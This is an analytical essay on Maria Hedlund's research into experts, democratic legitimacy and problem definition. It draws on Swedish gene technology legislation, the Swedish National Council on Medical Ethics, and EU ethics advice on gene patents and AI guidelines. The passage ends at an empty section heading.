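# Maria Hedlund on experts, democracy and legitimacy in governing new technology

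## The conflict between expert authority and democratic rule

Maria Hedlund, a political scientist at Lund University in Sweden, studies the role of experts when democracies regulate new technology. Hedlund's central claim is that governments need experts to inform these decisions, but that expert knowledge gives nobody the right to settle which values the decisions should serve. The claim goes back to Hedlund's 2007 doctoral thesis at Lund, on how Sweden wrote its laws on medical gene technology between 1981 and 2006. Hedlund has since applied it to ethics advice in the European Union and to artificial intelligence (AI). According to Lund University, Hedlund led a project from 2019 to 2023 on how different ways of dividing responsibility will affect AI's long-term development.

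Writing a rule on embryo testing requires both technical knowledge and value judgments. At the time of Hedlund's doctorate, Swedish law let clinics examine fertilised eggs during IVF treatment and discard those with a hereditary disposition for severe disease. Anyone drafting such a rule needs geneticists and doctors to explain how often the test gives a wrong result and whether it harms the embryo. But the drafter also has to decide which diseases are severe enough, and whether sorting embryos will change how society views people who live with those diseases. Geneticists may have strong views on these questions, but their training gives them no authority to settle them. Hedlund (2007) makes the same division in *Demokratiska genvägar* ("Democratic Shortcuts"), where medical experts supply the technical input and citizens' values should decide what is desirable for society.

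Facts and values are harder to separate than the example suggests. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how scientific knowledge comes about and how societies use it, have long argued that no fixed boundary divides the two. Hedlund partly agrees. She accepts that a statement about a material thing can count as a neutral fact, at least provisionally, but somebody has to select and combine the facts that bear on a decision, and that selection involves values. She therefore holds that politics contains no purely technical questions. Telling experts to stick to the facts will not solve much, since experts help to decide what counts as factual. Sheila Jasanoff, an STS scholar whom Hedlund cites, observed that experts tend to label whatever falls within their own competence "science" and the rest "values" or "policy".

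### What a democratic decision requires

To judge whether a lawmaking process was democratic, Hedlund first had to say what democracy requires. Her dissertation starts from the idea of rule by the people, which assumes that all people have equal worth and are able to govern themselves. Equality and autonomy are therefore the basic goods. Together they mean that each person should have as much say over their own life and the life of the community as is compatible with the same say for everyone else. The economist Joseph Schumpeter denied that people can govern themselves. He thought citizens were impulsive, ignorant and easily led, and he did not expect education to help. Hedlund finds this view contemptuous and elitist and proceeds from the opposite premise, so she offers little rebuttal to readers who share Schumpeter's doubts.

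Representative democracy is the starting point for practical reasons. Modern states are too large for everyone to decide everything, but they can meet the modest demand of one person, one vote, and voters can remove politicians who have failed them. Elections are an imprecise form of control, though, because voters have to judge a whole package of policies at once. Between elections, people with money and contacts can use informal channels that others lack to get what they want.

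To make up for this, Hedlund borrows selectively from two other schools of democratic theory. Participatory theorists want citizens to share directly in decisions between elections. Hedlund adopts their citizen perspective, the view that every standpoint is partial and that a decision process should therefore include as many as possible. But people with time and education tend to dominate participatory forums, and on Hedlund's account a law can be democratic even if officials draft it without ordinary citizens present.

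Deliberative theorists hold that decision-makers must explain in public why they chose one option and rejected others, and give reasons that even opponents can accept as reasons. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that free and rational discussion aims at consensus. Hedlund disagrees, arguing that questions of value have no single right answer, that pressure to agree can stifle debate, and that voters can't hold anyone to account if every party supports the same decision. Calm, academic argument is not a neutral procedure either. Hedlund cites research by Lynn Sanders on American juries, in which well-educated white men talked more and were listened to more, while other jurors ignored women and black members however good their arguments were. Hedlund notes that this is a single study, but it casts doubt on the hope that the best argument wins no matter who makes it.

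Hedlund draws two tests of a decision process from these ideas. The first is whether people have *opportunities of expression*, meaning that anyone who feels concerned by an issue can get their view to the decision-makers, and that people at least sometimes do. The second is *responsivity*, Hedlund's word for decision-makers answering a view openly, with reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Silence counts as no responsivity, dismissal without argument as very little, and a reasoned refusal as a high degree. A group therefore has no democratic complaint merely because it lost the argument, although Hedlund would see a problem if only experts ever won.

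A process that passes these tests gives its decisions *democratic legitimacy*, the standing a decision has because citizens had an equal chance to influence it and can see the reasons for it. Good results cannot replace this. Hedlund considers a government of experts whose decisions citizens like but cannot influence, and concludes that it is not a democracy. (Nor is a state that follows fair procedures and votes to persecute a minority.)

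Under this norm, elected bodies make the decisions and answer for them to voters. Experts inform these bodies and may sit on the committees that prepare a law, preferably in a way that lets outsiders trace who made which arguments. The public must be able to comment on a proposal while it is still open, and must get an answer.

Many STS scholars defend public participation by arguing that ordinary people know things that scientists have missed. Their standard example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, whom nobody consulted on how the local soil took up radioactivity after the Chernobyl accident. Hedlund thinks this is the wrong reason to include the public, because it treats people as a sort of expert and leaves out everyone who has a stake in the matter but no special knowledge of it. In Hedlund's view, scientists should deal with the uncertainty in science, and citizens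 should have influence over how society uses it. Hedlund also gives some weight to the quality of decisions. *Democratic expert influence through bioethical advisory commissions?* (2010) defends the democratic legitimacy of expert advice both for its own sake and because it makes for better political decisions.

### Two kinds of worry about experts

Politicians firmly believe that they make better decisions after consulting experts. Hedlund's example is Ingvar Carlsson, Sweden's incoming prime minister when the ferry *Estonia* sank in September 1994. The next morning, Carlsson told a television reporter that every effort must go into raising the ship, but this proved impossible. In his memoirs, he attributed the mistake partly to having had no expert to turn to.

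Hedlund (2023), in *Ethicisation and Reliance on Ethics Expertise*, raises epistemic and democratic doubts about this belief. The epistemic doubt is that expert advice may not lead to better-informed or more rational decisions. Experts make mistakes, and ideology or bias can affect their judgement. Even sound advice has no effect unless politicians act on it, and carbon dioxide emissions have kept rising even though scientists know they need to be cut. Some failures to act on advice arise because governments have to balance interests and values as well as facts. It is harder to excuse the symbolic use of advice, which Hedlund describes by drawing on the political scientist Christina Boswell. Decision-makers cite experts to look rational, to strengthen their case in a dispute, or to support a position they have already taken.

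The dissertation quotes a 2006 book of interviews in which some Swedish politicians spoke frankly about how they use research. Lena Hjelm-Wallén, a former Social Democratic minister, said politicians probably turn to research most often to find results that support their own arguments. Ulf Kristersson, a Moderate who later became prime minister, said he took in research that strengthened his view. A third politician, Erik Nilsson, regretted the habit. Three interviews cannot show how common the habit is, but they suggest it is more than an academic's suspicion.

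Giving experts political influence would raise a concern about democratic equality even if they were always right and politicians always listened. An expert involved in political decisions has more influence than other citizens, and may use it on matters where the expertise gives no special insight. Experts' personal values can also enter their professional judgements and acquire what Hedlund calls "a fact-like status", after which nobody thinks of debating them. In *Why are expert committee deliberations in need of democratic control?*, Hedlund (2011) reports critics' objections that governments rarely appoint committee members openly and that voters normally have no means of holding those members to account.

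Hedlund's dissertation lists several reasons why heavy expert involvement might make a process less democratic. Influence may be a fixed sum, so experts gain it at others' expense. Politicians gain credibility by relying on experts, and may side with them when experts and the public disagree. But politicians also need democratic legitimacy, which gives them a motive to side with the public. Hedlund suspects the strongest reason is that experts are used to arguing about their specialty and can steer both the subject and the language of a debate, until everyone else has to talk as they do to be heard. Hedlund does not consider expert influence undemocratic in itself, but finds it more troubling when nobody can trace it.

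More reliable experts would ease the epistemic worry but could well make the democratic one worse, because politicians and voters would have less reason to question them. Hedlund therefore does not look to better advice for a solution, and insists that a democracy should settle questions of value through public deliberation. The same applies to advice from moral philosophers, the subject of Hedlund's 2014 article *Ethics expertise in political regulation of biomedicine*.

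### Why problem definition matters most

Experts can shape a law without voting on it by defining the problem it addresses. This *problem definition* determines what the issue is about, and therefore which solutions and viewpoints count as relevant. Hedlund calls it "the most important stage in political decision-making processes".

The dissertation's main example is traffic congestion. If congestion is treated as a mobility problem, the natural remedy is to build more motorways, but if it is treated as an environmental problem, the remedy may be better public transport, so that people drive less. The case for Stockholm's congestion charge shifted in a similar way. Before the 2006 election, its advocates described it as a way to cut emissions in the city centre, but under the new government it became a way to pay for new roads.

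The way an issue is defined implies what causes it and how it might be solved. It also determines whose knowledge decision-makers will ask for. An issue described in narrow technical terms attracts a few specialists, while one linked to freedom or justice draws in many more people. For example, a government that defines its task in embryo testing as making the test safe will consult geneticists. If a disability organisation then objects to selecting embryos at all, it seems to be talking about something else, and officials can politely set its objection aside. Issues tend to be defined early, before there is a proposal for the public to react to, and experts have a head start because they are usually the first to know what a new technique can do. People who can only comment on a finished bill have much less influence than those who help decide its purpose.

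Hedlund applies both tests, expression and responsivity, to the definition that guides a process and to the details within that definition. A process is most democratic when people can challenge the definition, propose others, and get reasoned answers. It is less democratic when they can discuss only the details, and least democratic when they can discuss neither.

Hedlund concedes that defining a problem early narrows the debate, whoever does it, and that experts do not necessarily define problems more narrowly than politicians do. Participants may also redefine a problem halfway through. A narrow debate therefore does not prove that experts hold power, and an investigator has to find out who set the terms and whether anybody tried to change them.

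### Pamuk's alternative

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk places the decisive choices even earlier, in the research itself. According to Hedlund's 2024 review of Pamuk's book *Politics and Expertise* (2021), Pamuk argues that scientific findings are always incomplete, uncertain and partial, and that scientists' judgements about what is worth studying determine which policies later look possible. Those judgements rest on values, so she thinks citizens should be able to examine them. One of her examples is a Brazilian ecological farming movement that opposed genetically modified crops. The biotechnology companies answered that no study had found any harm, but the studies often defined safety in molecular terms, while the movement was worried about biodiversity, food security and whether small farmers could go on feeding themselves.

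Pamuk's remedy is a science court. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an earlier version in the 1960s and 1970s. Rival experts would cross-examine each other before impartial scientific judges, with facts kept apart from values. Minnesota's governor tried to use the idea in 1976 to settle a dispute over a power line across farmland, but the farmers refused to take part because they saw the separation of facts from politics as a cover for handing political power to technicians. Pamuk sides with the farmers. In her version, citizens start a case by petition, competing experts argue it, and a randomly selected jury of citizens questions them and weighs facts and values together. The jury might consider, for example, whether to impose a national lockdown in a pandemic. It would vote only on whether uncertain evidence is good enough to act on, not on what is true.

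Hedlund calls Pamuk's book impressive and important, and approves that it does not rest the case for participation on lay knowledge. The reservations, which Hedlund describes as marginal, are that Pamuk takes her idea of democracy somewhat for granted and perhaps expects too much of participation. Since citizens disagree, Hedlund asks how jurors can reach a decision if they cannot agree on what counts as convincing evidence.

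Hedlund's dissertation offers part of an answer. In it, she argues that people can agree on a course of action for different reasons, without sharing principles, and a jury would need only that kind of agreement. Pamuk adds a concrete proposal for how citizens should exercise their influence in practice. Hedlund asks in the dissertation for more public dialogue and more responsive politicians, but expressly does not claim to have such proposals.

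## Swedish law on gene technology, 1981 to 2006

Sweden set up a parliamentary inquiry into gene technology in 1981 and passed its first laws on medical uses ten years later. An Act on genetic integrity brought many of the rules together on 1 July 2006. Each revision allowed more than the one before, and by the end few countries had more permissive rules. In *Democratic Shortcuts*, Hedlund set out to judge how democratic this process was and how far experts steered it.

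A Swedish law usually starts with a committee of inquiry, which the government appoints and gives written instructions. The committee publishes a report, and the ministry sends it to universities, agencies and interest groups for comment before the government drafts a bill. Hedlund collected the official papers from each step, which record the arguments people were willing to make officially but not their private conversations. She also interviewed 21 politicians, committee members, ethics advisers and officials in 2005 and 2006. Several central figures declined, and those who agreed spoke under their own names about colleagues in a small field, so she does not base any conclusion on interviews alone. She also does not try to establish anyone's private motives.

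Hedlund organized 25 years of documents using a model by the policy scholar Geert Teisman, which divides a long process into rounds. A round ends when one or more participants settle on a definition of the problem and a solution to it. She counts nine rounds, some of which overlap. The first four cover early ethical norms, IVF, the 1991 laws and an unpopular report on biotechnology. Her democratic assessment concentrates on the last five, which cover embryo testing and egg donation, a broad inquiry into genetic integrity, embryonic stem cells (two rounds) and the 2006 Act.

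### Who got a hearing and who got an answer

In these rounds Hedlund applied her two tests, opportunities of expression and responsivity, separately to two groups of views. The first group accepted the *authoritative* problem definition, the one that guided the eventual decision, and the second started from a different definition.

People had fairly good opportunities to express their views. Critics wrote motions, reservations, consultation responses and newspaper articles, and many of them rejected the authoritative definition. The government took five years to produce a bill on egg donation, which gave opponents and supporters time to organise. But nearly everyone who spoke belonged to a political, scientific or media elite, and some decisions were hard for anybody else to follow. In the early 1990s a small circle of officials and medical experts worked out the rules for embryo testing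 without checking one another's facts, and clinics began testing before it was formally allowed. Hedlund relies here partly on a 1999 study by the philosopher Christian Munthe. The government later told the committee on genetic integrity to promote public debate, but did not say how and never checked whether it had. Ministers held a press seminar on the new Act only after they had written the proposal.

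Responsivity was much weaker, and it depended heavily on whether a view fitted the authoritative definition. For example, Sweden decided to allow egg donation but not to let a couple use a donated egg and donated sperm together, because officials thought a child should have a genetic link to at least one parent. A majority of Smer, the Swedish National Council on Medical Ethics, which advises the government, had supported this rule. In four of the dissenting statements attached to Smer's opinion, dissenters objected that genetic ties did not matter enough to justify the ban. One of Smer's own advisers, P. C. Jersild, warned that stressing these ties could evoke racist ideologies. Nobody answered the objections, and later documents repeated that the genetic link was important.

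The government replied to other critics without addressing their objections. When it moved to allow research on embryonic stem cells, several legal bodies wanted parliament to decide first whether such research should be permitted. The government replied that the research was medically promising. Some critics also objected that research ethics review considers only the risks to people taking part in a study, and asked for a wider discussion of the effects on society. The government referred them to that same review and to Smer.

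Chatrine Påhlsson, a Christian Democrat on Smer, was among those who called for citizens to help decide how society should use gene technology. Hedlund says decision-makers never answered this call, which is slightly too strong given her own account. She allows that the creation of Smer in 1985 might count as a reply to an earlier version of the call. In 2000 a committee on biotechnology also proposed a council, on a Danish model, where experts, politicians and citizens could talk to each other. Nobody argued against involving citizens as such, but Smer objected that the committee had gone beyond its instructions, and the proposal disappeared with the rest of the committee's report.

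Hedlund considers the way Sweden developed its rules on genetic information more democratic than its handling of stem cells. Around 1990, MPs and consulted organisations warned that employers and insurers might demand the results of genetic tests. They got no direct reply at the time, but in 1996 the health ministry gave detailed reasons for treating genetic information as a special case and proposed a law. Clinical geneticists and the insurance industry joined a working group, the state and the insurers signed a temporary agreement, and the 2006 Act eventually provided protection. On stem cells, the Swedish Research Council approached the government directly, and the position it first put forward survived almost unchanged.

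Hedlund concludes that experts drove the process, mainly because they defined the problems. Politicians repeatedly had to decide whether a particular new technique was acceptable, and rarely discussed whether medicine should be the remedy for childlessness. Smer had raised this question in 1987, when it criticised the habit of treating childlessness as a catastrophe. It also wanted adoption to be available on the same financial terms as IVF, but nobody took up the suggestion.

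It is less clear that expert influence caused the poor responsivity. Hedlund says she cannot tell whether outsiders went unheard because of the experts or because national politics in Sweden generally works that way. She studied one process in one country, so she had no law on a less technical subject to compare it with. Many of the unanswered objections came from Christian Democrats, who held that an embryo is already human life and who were a small opposition party in the later rounds. A majority can ignore a small party's objections whether or not experts are involved. Hedlund also worked backwards from formal decisions, so she left out opinions that never reached the government or parliament. She thinks including them would have made opportunities of expression look better and responsivity look worse.

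### How the ban on heritable gene therapy weakened

Gene therapy on reproductive cells alters eggs, sperm or newly fertilised eggs, so later generations can inherit the change. Smer called it ethically unacceptable in 1987. In 1991 parliament banned experiments aimed at developing such methods, as well as the implantation of any fertilised egg that had been part of an experiment. Nobody could yet carry out the therapy, and Swedish governments do not normally legislate against things that do not exist. The government made an exception because it feared unpredictable effects on future generations and attempts to breed better humans.

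By 2004 researchers had found a possible use for heritable genetic changes. Some severe diseases come from faulty DNA in the mitochondria, which lie outside the cell nucleus. In principle, a doctor could replace the nucleus of a donor's egg with the mother's. The child would get nearly all its genes from its parents but healthy mitochondria from the donor, and could pass these on. The committee on genetic integrity, citing discussions among researchers, proposed to let scientists develop such methods while keeping the ban on producing heritable changes. It argued that the old rule amounted to a ban on thoughts, because it prohibited experiments based on their purpose and not on what the researcher did. Smer agreed, and preferred to base decisions about applications on knowledge instead of fears.

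Several consulted organisations were worried, but the government answered none of their points. Uppsala University warned of side effects in later generations, and the disability organisation DHR pointed out that children would inherit any mistake. A centre for applied ethics at Linköping University saw a case for eliminating a disease from a family, but noted that testing embryos and choosing a healthy one would be simpler and cheaper for most diseases.

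The government's draft bill of November 2005 went further than the committee. It proposed to remove the statutory ban on producing heritable changes and let research ethics committees judge each project. Researchers hold the majority on these committees, which weigh a project's scientific value against the risks to participants. It is not their job to consider whether a technique will change how society sees disabled people. Treating patients would still require a new decision by parliament. At the press seminar, a journalist asked how developing a method could be legal if using it was not. The health minister, Ylva Johansson, and the geneticist Jan Wahlström struggled to explain, and said researchers would now be free to "think, but not do".

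Hedlund sees a pattern in which whatever became technically possible sooner or later became ethically acceptable. The official papers do not explain why the government went further than its committee, and she suspects *invisible expert influence*. She infers this when a decision changes direction without explanation and the new direction matches what experts wanted, or could reasonably be expected to want. This is weak evidence, because politicians can come to agree with experts for their own reasons, and the outcome would look the same. The Council on Legislation, which vets draft bills, had also criticised a ban that depended on the purpose of an experiment, so some of the pressure for change may have come from lawyers. Nor do the papers show that researchers asked for the extra step the government took. But even without proof that experts were behind the change, Hedlund can show that something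 went wrong, because the government relaxed a rule it had once thought important enough to impose twice, and the public had no way to find out why.

### Smer: open inside, closed outside

Smer grew out of a parliamentary hearing in September 1984. Two Social Democrats, Bengt Lindqvist and Margareta Persson, had submitted a motion saying that these questions must not be left to specialists, however difficult they seemed. The government set up the council in March 1985 as a link between science, public opinion and the responsible politicians. It had a chair, seven political members and seven advisers, drawn from medicine, ethics, law, the church and elsewhere. The politicians make the decisions, which is unusual among European ethics councils. The health ministry appoints everyone for renewable three-year terms, and a few people had served since the beginning. Smer meets once a month in private,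 and its members normally continue their discussions until they agree.

Members told Hedlund that everyone could speak freely and that arguments counted for more than status. She accepts this description, although it comes from the members themselves, and calls Smer an association of "deliberating elites". Members also said that parliament nearly always reached the same conclusions as Smer, and Hedlund found nothing to contradict them, except possibly on stem cells. Smer connected politicians with researchers very well. It was also supposed to connect them with the public, but Hedlund found no such contact.

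The decision on "saviour siblings" illustrates this. Doctors can test embryos for a hereditary disease and for tissue type, so that the child can donate bone marrow to a sick brother or sister. In January 2004 Smer declined to take a position on the technique, and the committee on genetic integrity soon did the same. In March a newspaper reported that a Swedish family was planning to go to Belgium for the treatment. Wahlström, an adviser to both bodies, then argued for the technique in *Dagens Nyheter* with the immunologist Anders Fasth. Fasth spoke at a Smer meeting in May. In September Smer supported cautious use, and the government followed its advice.

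Smer had changed its position in its own response to the consultation, so the other consulted organisations had no chance to comment on the new one. Hedlund attributes the change partly to the doctors, but she thinks the family's story probably mattered too, because Wahlström had already been on Smer when it declined to take a position. Hans-Gunnar Axberger, the committee's chief secretary, told Hedlund that a single case like this can be enough because the political system cannot resist it.

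Hedlund suggests that Smer hold events where its members discuss medical ethics with citizens, and invite the public to listen to panel debates. She also calls for more research on how to make advisory bodies democratic. These modest proposals may not meet her own standard, because the audience at a panel debate can hear the arguments but has no say over how Smer defines the problem. The Danish-style council proposed in 2000 would have gone further if it had let citizens help set the agenda.

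### Should expert committees meet in public?

Hedlund defended a more general demand for openness in the first of two conference papers in 2011, drawing partly on observations of Smer. She argued that in a democracy every part of the policy process should be open to public criticism, especially advice on sensitive ethical questions. She was replying to two arguments against democratic control of expert committees. One is that politicians must be free to ask for advice on any subject and in any form. The other is that committees think better, and so give politicians better information, when they don't have to worry about public review.

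This reply does not refute the second argument, which Holst and Molander, two researchers in Oslo, take more seriously. In *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, they cite evidence that publicity can lower the quality of deliberation, and note that some scholars want expert discussions to be confidential while the information behind them stays public. Smer's members told Hedlund that they could speak frankly because the meetings were closed. A council could keep its meetings private and still publish its evidence, its reasons and any dissent, as Smer did to some extent over egg donation. That would meet most of what Hedlund asks for under responsivity, but it would not help people who want to influence which questions the council takes up.

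Holst and Molander think that modern democracies cannot do without experts, and that the main task is to design institutions that keep them reliable. The difficulty is that non-experts usually can't judge an expert's reasons for themselves. They have to trust the expert's professional community to catch mistakes, so they need grounds for that trust. The authors propose three kinds of safeguard:

- **Conduct:** written standards for how experts investigate a question, with penalties for sloppy work and the exclusion of people who have a stake in the outcome.
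- **Judgements:** review by other experts, by people from other disciplines, by officials and by the public, who should also press experts to say what they do not know.
- **Working conditions:** groups instead of lone experts, with members from different fields.

Some of these safeguards would have helped in Sweden. An outside review might have caught the unchecked facts about embryo testing, and a rule on conflicts of interest would at least have raised questions about doctors advising on techniques they wanted to use. But reviewers from the same field would probably have accepted the same definition of the problem. Bringing in other disciplines might widen that definition, though the participants would still be experts.

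Holst and Molander differ from Hedlund in their priorities. They agree that a political system must also include citizens and treat them with respect, but they justify expert bodies mainly by the quality of the decisions that result. Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022) say in *Expertise, policy-making and democracy* that governments should democratise expert bodies only in ways that do not weaken the experts' contribution to knowledge. That condition is hard to reconcile with Hedlund's first 2011 paper, which calls for public scrutiny of expert committees despite the argument that they deliberate better without it.

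Christensen and colleagues also count Nordic consultations among the useful checks on experts, and report that a major proposal can attract several hundred written responses. Hedlund's findings suggest some caution, because Swedish ministries collected criticism from a wide range of organisations but were not obliged to answer it, and often didn't.

Lund University lists the second 2011 paper as *Why does inclusion of political representatives in advisory expert committees hamper democracy?*, a title that presupposes the harm. Four years earlier, Hedlund had credited Smer's political members with giving it a democratic basis that most of its European counterparts lacked. The Swedish case suggests how their presence could also hamper democracy. When MPs asked for a broader debate, the government could point to Smer, where politicians were already discussing the matter. Politicians who have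 agreed in private also have less reason to argue about it again in parliament, where voters could hear them.

Christensen and colleagues worry instead that political appointees with fixed views can distort an expert group's search for the truth. They recommend independent secretariats and more open selection of experts. These measures would protect experts from political pressure, but would not by themselves make the politicians' own disagreements public again.

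## Ethics advisers in the European Union: gene patents and AI guidelines

Smer's members usually kept talking until they agreed. In the 2014 article *Ethics expertise in political regulation of biomedicine*, Hedlund argues that politicians should not ask ethics councils for such agreement. She accepts that philosophers have real expertise in ethics, but thinks a democracy cannot rely on that expertise when politicians ask for one agreed recommendation.

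### Analysing moral questions and answering them

*Ethics expertise* is skill in analysing moral concepts, positions and arguments. For example, a philosopher can explain what follows for embryo research if an embryo has full moral status from conception, or if only a being with experiences can be harmed, without ruling on which view is right. Hedlund treats ethics expertise as expertise in the same sense as a climatologist's. *Moral expertise* would be skill in knowing which moral judgement is right. It could exist only if moral judgements can be objectively true, which is widely disputed.

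Hedlund doesn't need to settle that dispute because she draws on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's argument that, even if moral truths exist, moral disagreement would prevent us from identifying the moral experts. A Catholic and a utilitarian would choose different experts on the embryo, and neither could offer the other an independent test of expertise. Engineers also disagree, but people can test their expertise by checking whether the bridges they design stand up.

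The philosopher David Enoch argues that a good record can identify someone whose moral judgement deserves trust. In his example, an Israeli narrator supports each new war at first and decides a few weeks later that it was wrong. His colleague Alon objects from the first day. When another war breaks out and the narrator has to vote on funding it, Enoch thinks the narrator should follow Alon. Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, agrees that the narrator should follow Alon but disagrees about why. Alon has only predicted what the narrator would think after calming down, so his record is evidence of a cool head, not of superior moral knowledge. This reply also supports Waldron's position, because citizens who disagree about embryos do not all reach the same view later and so would never agree on whose record was good.

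The rest of Hedlund's 2014 argument applies her principle of an equal say to ethics councils. A council that recommends allowing a technique has had to choose between values. If its members must agree, politicians receive one answer when there may have been several, and are likely to treat it as expert knowledge. Hedlund wants councils to set out different positions and the reasons for each, and to leave the choice to the public and its elected representatives.

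Dowding stresses that a recommendation is only advice. He distinguishes authority over the content of a moral question, which he thinks nobody has, from *governance authority*, which a commission has because a government gave it a job. He says governments rarely accept a commission's advice in full and remain responsible for the resulting law. Hedlund concedes that recommendations are not decisions, but expects politicians who ask for moral guidance to base decisions on it. Neither counts how often governments depart from such advice. The Swedish parliament usually agrees with Smer, but this does not settle whether the advice influences its decisions, because Smer's political members may have known what their parties would accept.

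The argument has less force against a council that publishes its disagreements. In 2002 the EU's ethics group issued a non-unanimous opinion on stem cell patents, as AgenSIR's *European Ethics Group* reported. The essay *The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies* expressly rejects consensus as a condition for ethics bodies' proposals. Hedlund's alternative would also leave a council with considerable power, because somebody has to decide which positions to list, and by her own reasoning about facts, that decision involves values.

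### Ethicisation and the two kinds of misplaced reliance

In the article on ethicisation, published online in 2023 and in print in 2024, Hedlund examines what happens when governments treat a policy problem as ethical. *Ethicisation* is the tendency to frame problems this way, possibly at the expense of their political, legal or economic sides. For example, a debate about whether gene patents offend human dignity may leave little time to discuss who will profit from them.

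Hedlund thinks the use of ethics advice can go wrong in two ways. *Under-reliance* means asking for ethics advice and then not acting on it, so that the advice serves as an alibi. This can happen without anyone intending it, when there is no means of enforcing the advice. *Over-reliance* means treating an issue as fully dealt with because ethics experts have advised on it.

The risk of over-reliance depends partly on how broadly a government defines ethics. If the definition is narrow, the advisers may leave out how costs and benefits are distributed. If it is broad, they will cover more but may leave less room for citizens' concerns. Hedlund takes this last point from Annabelle Littoz-Monnet's *Governing through expertise* (2020), a study of how the EU uses ethics experts.

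### The gene patent directive

In 1988 the European Commission, worried about competition from Japan and the United States, proposed a directive to harmonise national rules on patents for biotechnological inventions. Citizens objected to patents on human biological material, and ethical disputes were the main reason the directive took ten years to pass. In 1991 the Commission appointed a Group of Advisers on the Ethical Implications of Biotechnology. *Mapping the role of official bioethics advice in the governance of biotechnologies* (Mohr, Busby and colleagues, 2012) describes the creation of the EU's ethics body as a response to political impasse and a perceived lack of democratic legitimacy.

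The Group of Advisers on the Ethical Implications of Biotechnology first had six members: the moral philosopher Mary Warnock and five people from law and genetics. On its own initiative, the group gave its view of the directive in its *Opinion on Ethical Questions Arising from the Commission Proposal* (1993). The advisers raised no ethical objection to biotechnology patents as such, but they wanted the law to exclude genes of unknown function and asked the Community to oppose the commercial exploitation of the human body. They also called it a "democratic imperative" to inform the public about the social, legal and ethical implications of biotechnology.

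The European Parliament nevertheless rejected the text in March 1995. The Commission made a new proposal in December that took more account of ethics. The advisers issued a second opinion on patents in September 1996, and the EU adopted the directive in 1998.

Hedlund regards this as a case of under-reliance. The Commission stressed the importance of ethics but did not require its advisers to have academic training in it. It also restricted them to general principles, so they could not assess particular patents. Hedlund infers that the Commission was not mainly looking for the best ethical advice, and may have wanted to calm or bypass public unease. She quotes a 2008 article by Helen Busby and two co-authors, who thought the directive "might never have been adopted" without the group's approval. They also found that the group helped biotechnology gain acceptance although the group's own constitutional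 position was "grey", because the EU treaties gave it no firm basis.

This evidence supports the claim that the group's approval was politically useful, though Parliament's vote in 1995 shows that it was not enough. It is also weak evidence of under-reliance, because a government can both follow advice and use it to win an argument. The preamble to the adopted directive rules out patents on a mere DNA sequence with no indication of its function, which is close to what the advisers had requested in 1993. Parliament's objections may have influenced this wording more than the advisers did, but the Commission did not simply ignore the advisers' opinion.

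Hedlund also mentions that the European Patent Office criticized the group for using unclear concepts and for not distinguishing embryonic stem cells from other kinds. This criticism presumably concerns the group's later work on stem cells, so it has little bearing on the advice that preceded the directive.

The figure of one philosopher in six applies only to the first group. By the end of the second mandate in 1996, the group had nine members, according to *Ethical implications of biotechnology*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The Commission then replaced it with a European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. CORDIS's *Commission creates new Group for ethics, science and new technologies* lists twelve members, four of them from philosophy or theology. If having few philosophers shows a lack of interest in ethics, the Commission's interest grew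 over time.

### The AI guidelines

In 2018 the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), whose tasks included writing ethics guidelines. Among its 52 members, Hedlund counted 23 from the AI industry, nine academics with doctorates in AI development, and eight academics from the social sciences or humanities, three of whom were scholarly ethicists. The Commission presented the members as "independent experts" when it announced the guidelines in April 2019.

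Companies, governments and professional bodies were publishing similar documents at the time. The research organisation AlgorithmWatch had listed 173 sets of guidelines when it last updated its inventory in April 2020, and Hedlund expected the total to approach or exceed 200. Both figures date from before the EU had a binding law on AI.

Hedlund bases her claim of under-reliance on weak enforcement. She cites Thilo Hagendorff and other critics of AI ethics, who argue that guidelines hardly changed what developers did because nobody made them comply. A company could also write its own principles to suggest that regulation was unnecessary. Developers did work on transparency and explainability, which mean making automated decisions understandable to people. But these values are among the easiest to express mathematically, and Hedlund worries that firms may present technical work they would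 have done anyway as an ethical measure. Thomas Metzinger, one of the ethicists in the AI HLEG, called its guidelines "a case of ethical white-washing", and Hedlund takes this as a sign that the worry is reasonable.

The claim of over-reliance is based on what AI guidelines leave out. Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 guidelines in 2019 and found that 70 had no principle on environmental sustainability. Guidelines also rarely covered the badly paid workers who label data for AI systems, or whether a given system should be built at all.

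Even the values that most guidelines included had problems that the guidelines seldom discussed. Explaining how a system reached a decision does not show that the decision was acceptable. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce discrimination, but collecting them can threaten privacy, and few guidelines explained how to resolve such conflicts. Hedlund argues that when a document is labelled "ethics guidelines", readers may conclude that whatever it leaves out, such as the environment or working conditions, is not an ethical matter, even if other rules already cover it.

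Some of these criticisms do not fit the Commission's guidelines. The AI HLEG included societal and environmental well-being among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The Commission also built on the guidelines when it proposed a binding law in 2021, which suggests that it did not want ethics as a substitute for regulation. The charge of using ethics as an alibi is more convincing against companies that wrote their own principles and had no outside body to enforce them.

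### What the number of ethicists can show

Hedlund draws opposite conclusions from similar facts. She takes the presence of one philosopher among the first six patent advisers as a sign that the Commission relied too little on ethics expertise. With three ethicists among the 52 members of the AI HLEG, she suggests that the Commission could have relied on them too much, since it expected so few people to supply all the ethics. She adds that the small number could also mean it relied on them too little.

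Both charges can be true if they concern different people. Officials may care little about ethics advice, while the public sees a group of independent experts and assumes that someone has dealt with the matter. But when both charges concern the Commission, the number of ethicists is not enough to tell which is right. Appointing more ethicists would not settle the question either. Hedlund thinks a group made up only of ethicists would be more likely to overlook other aspects, so almost any membership could count as evidence of a problem.

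A researcher could better test for under-reliance by comparing the advice with the final decision, and for over-reliance by checking whether politicians and journalists stopped raising other aspects of the issue once the advice appeared. Hedlund offers her cases as illustrations and does not carry out these tests. In the patent case, at least, the debate continued after the advisers' first opinion, since Parliament rejected the text less than eighteen months later.

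Hedlund makes her claims cautiously. She says that the Commission's aim "could have been" to tame public unease, and that nobody can know how much influence the three ethicists had inside the AI HLEG. She grants that the first guidelines on a new technology can hardly cover everything, and that they might start a public debate if nobody treats them as final. The Commission did say it wanted to include people from different parts of society. She ends hopefully, suggesting that people may appeal to ethics because they think it is important.

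Her remaining objection is that the problem had largely been defined by the time other people joined the discussion of AI. They could talk about how to make the technology ethical, but it was harder to start from what society needs and ask which technology would meet those needs.

### Do ethics committees help or hinder public debate?

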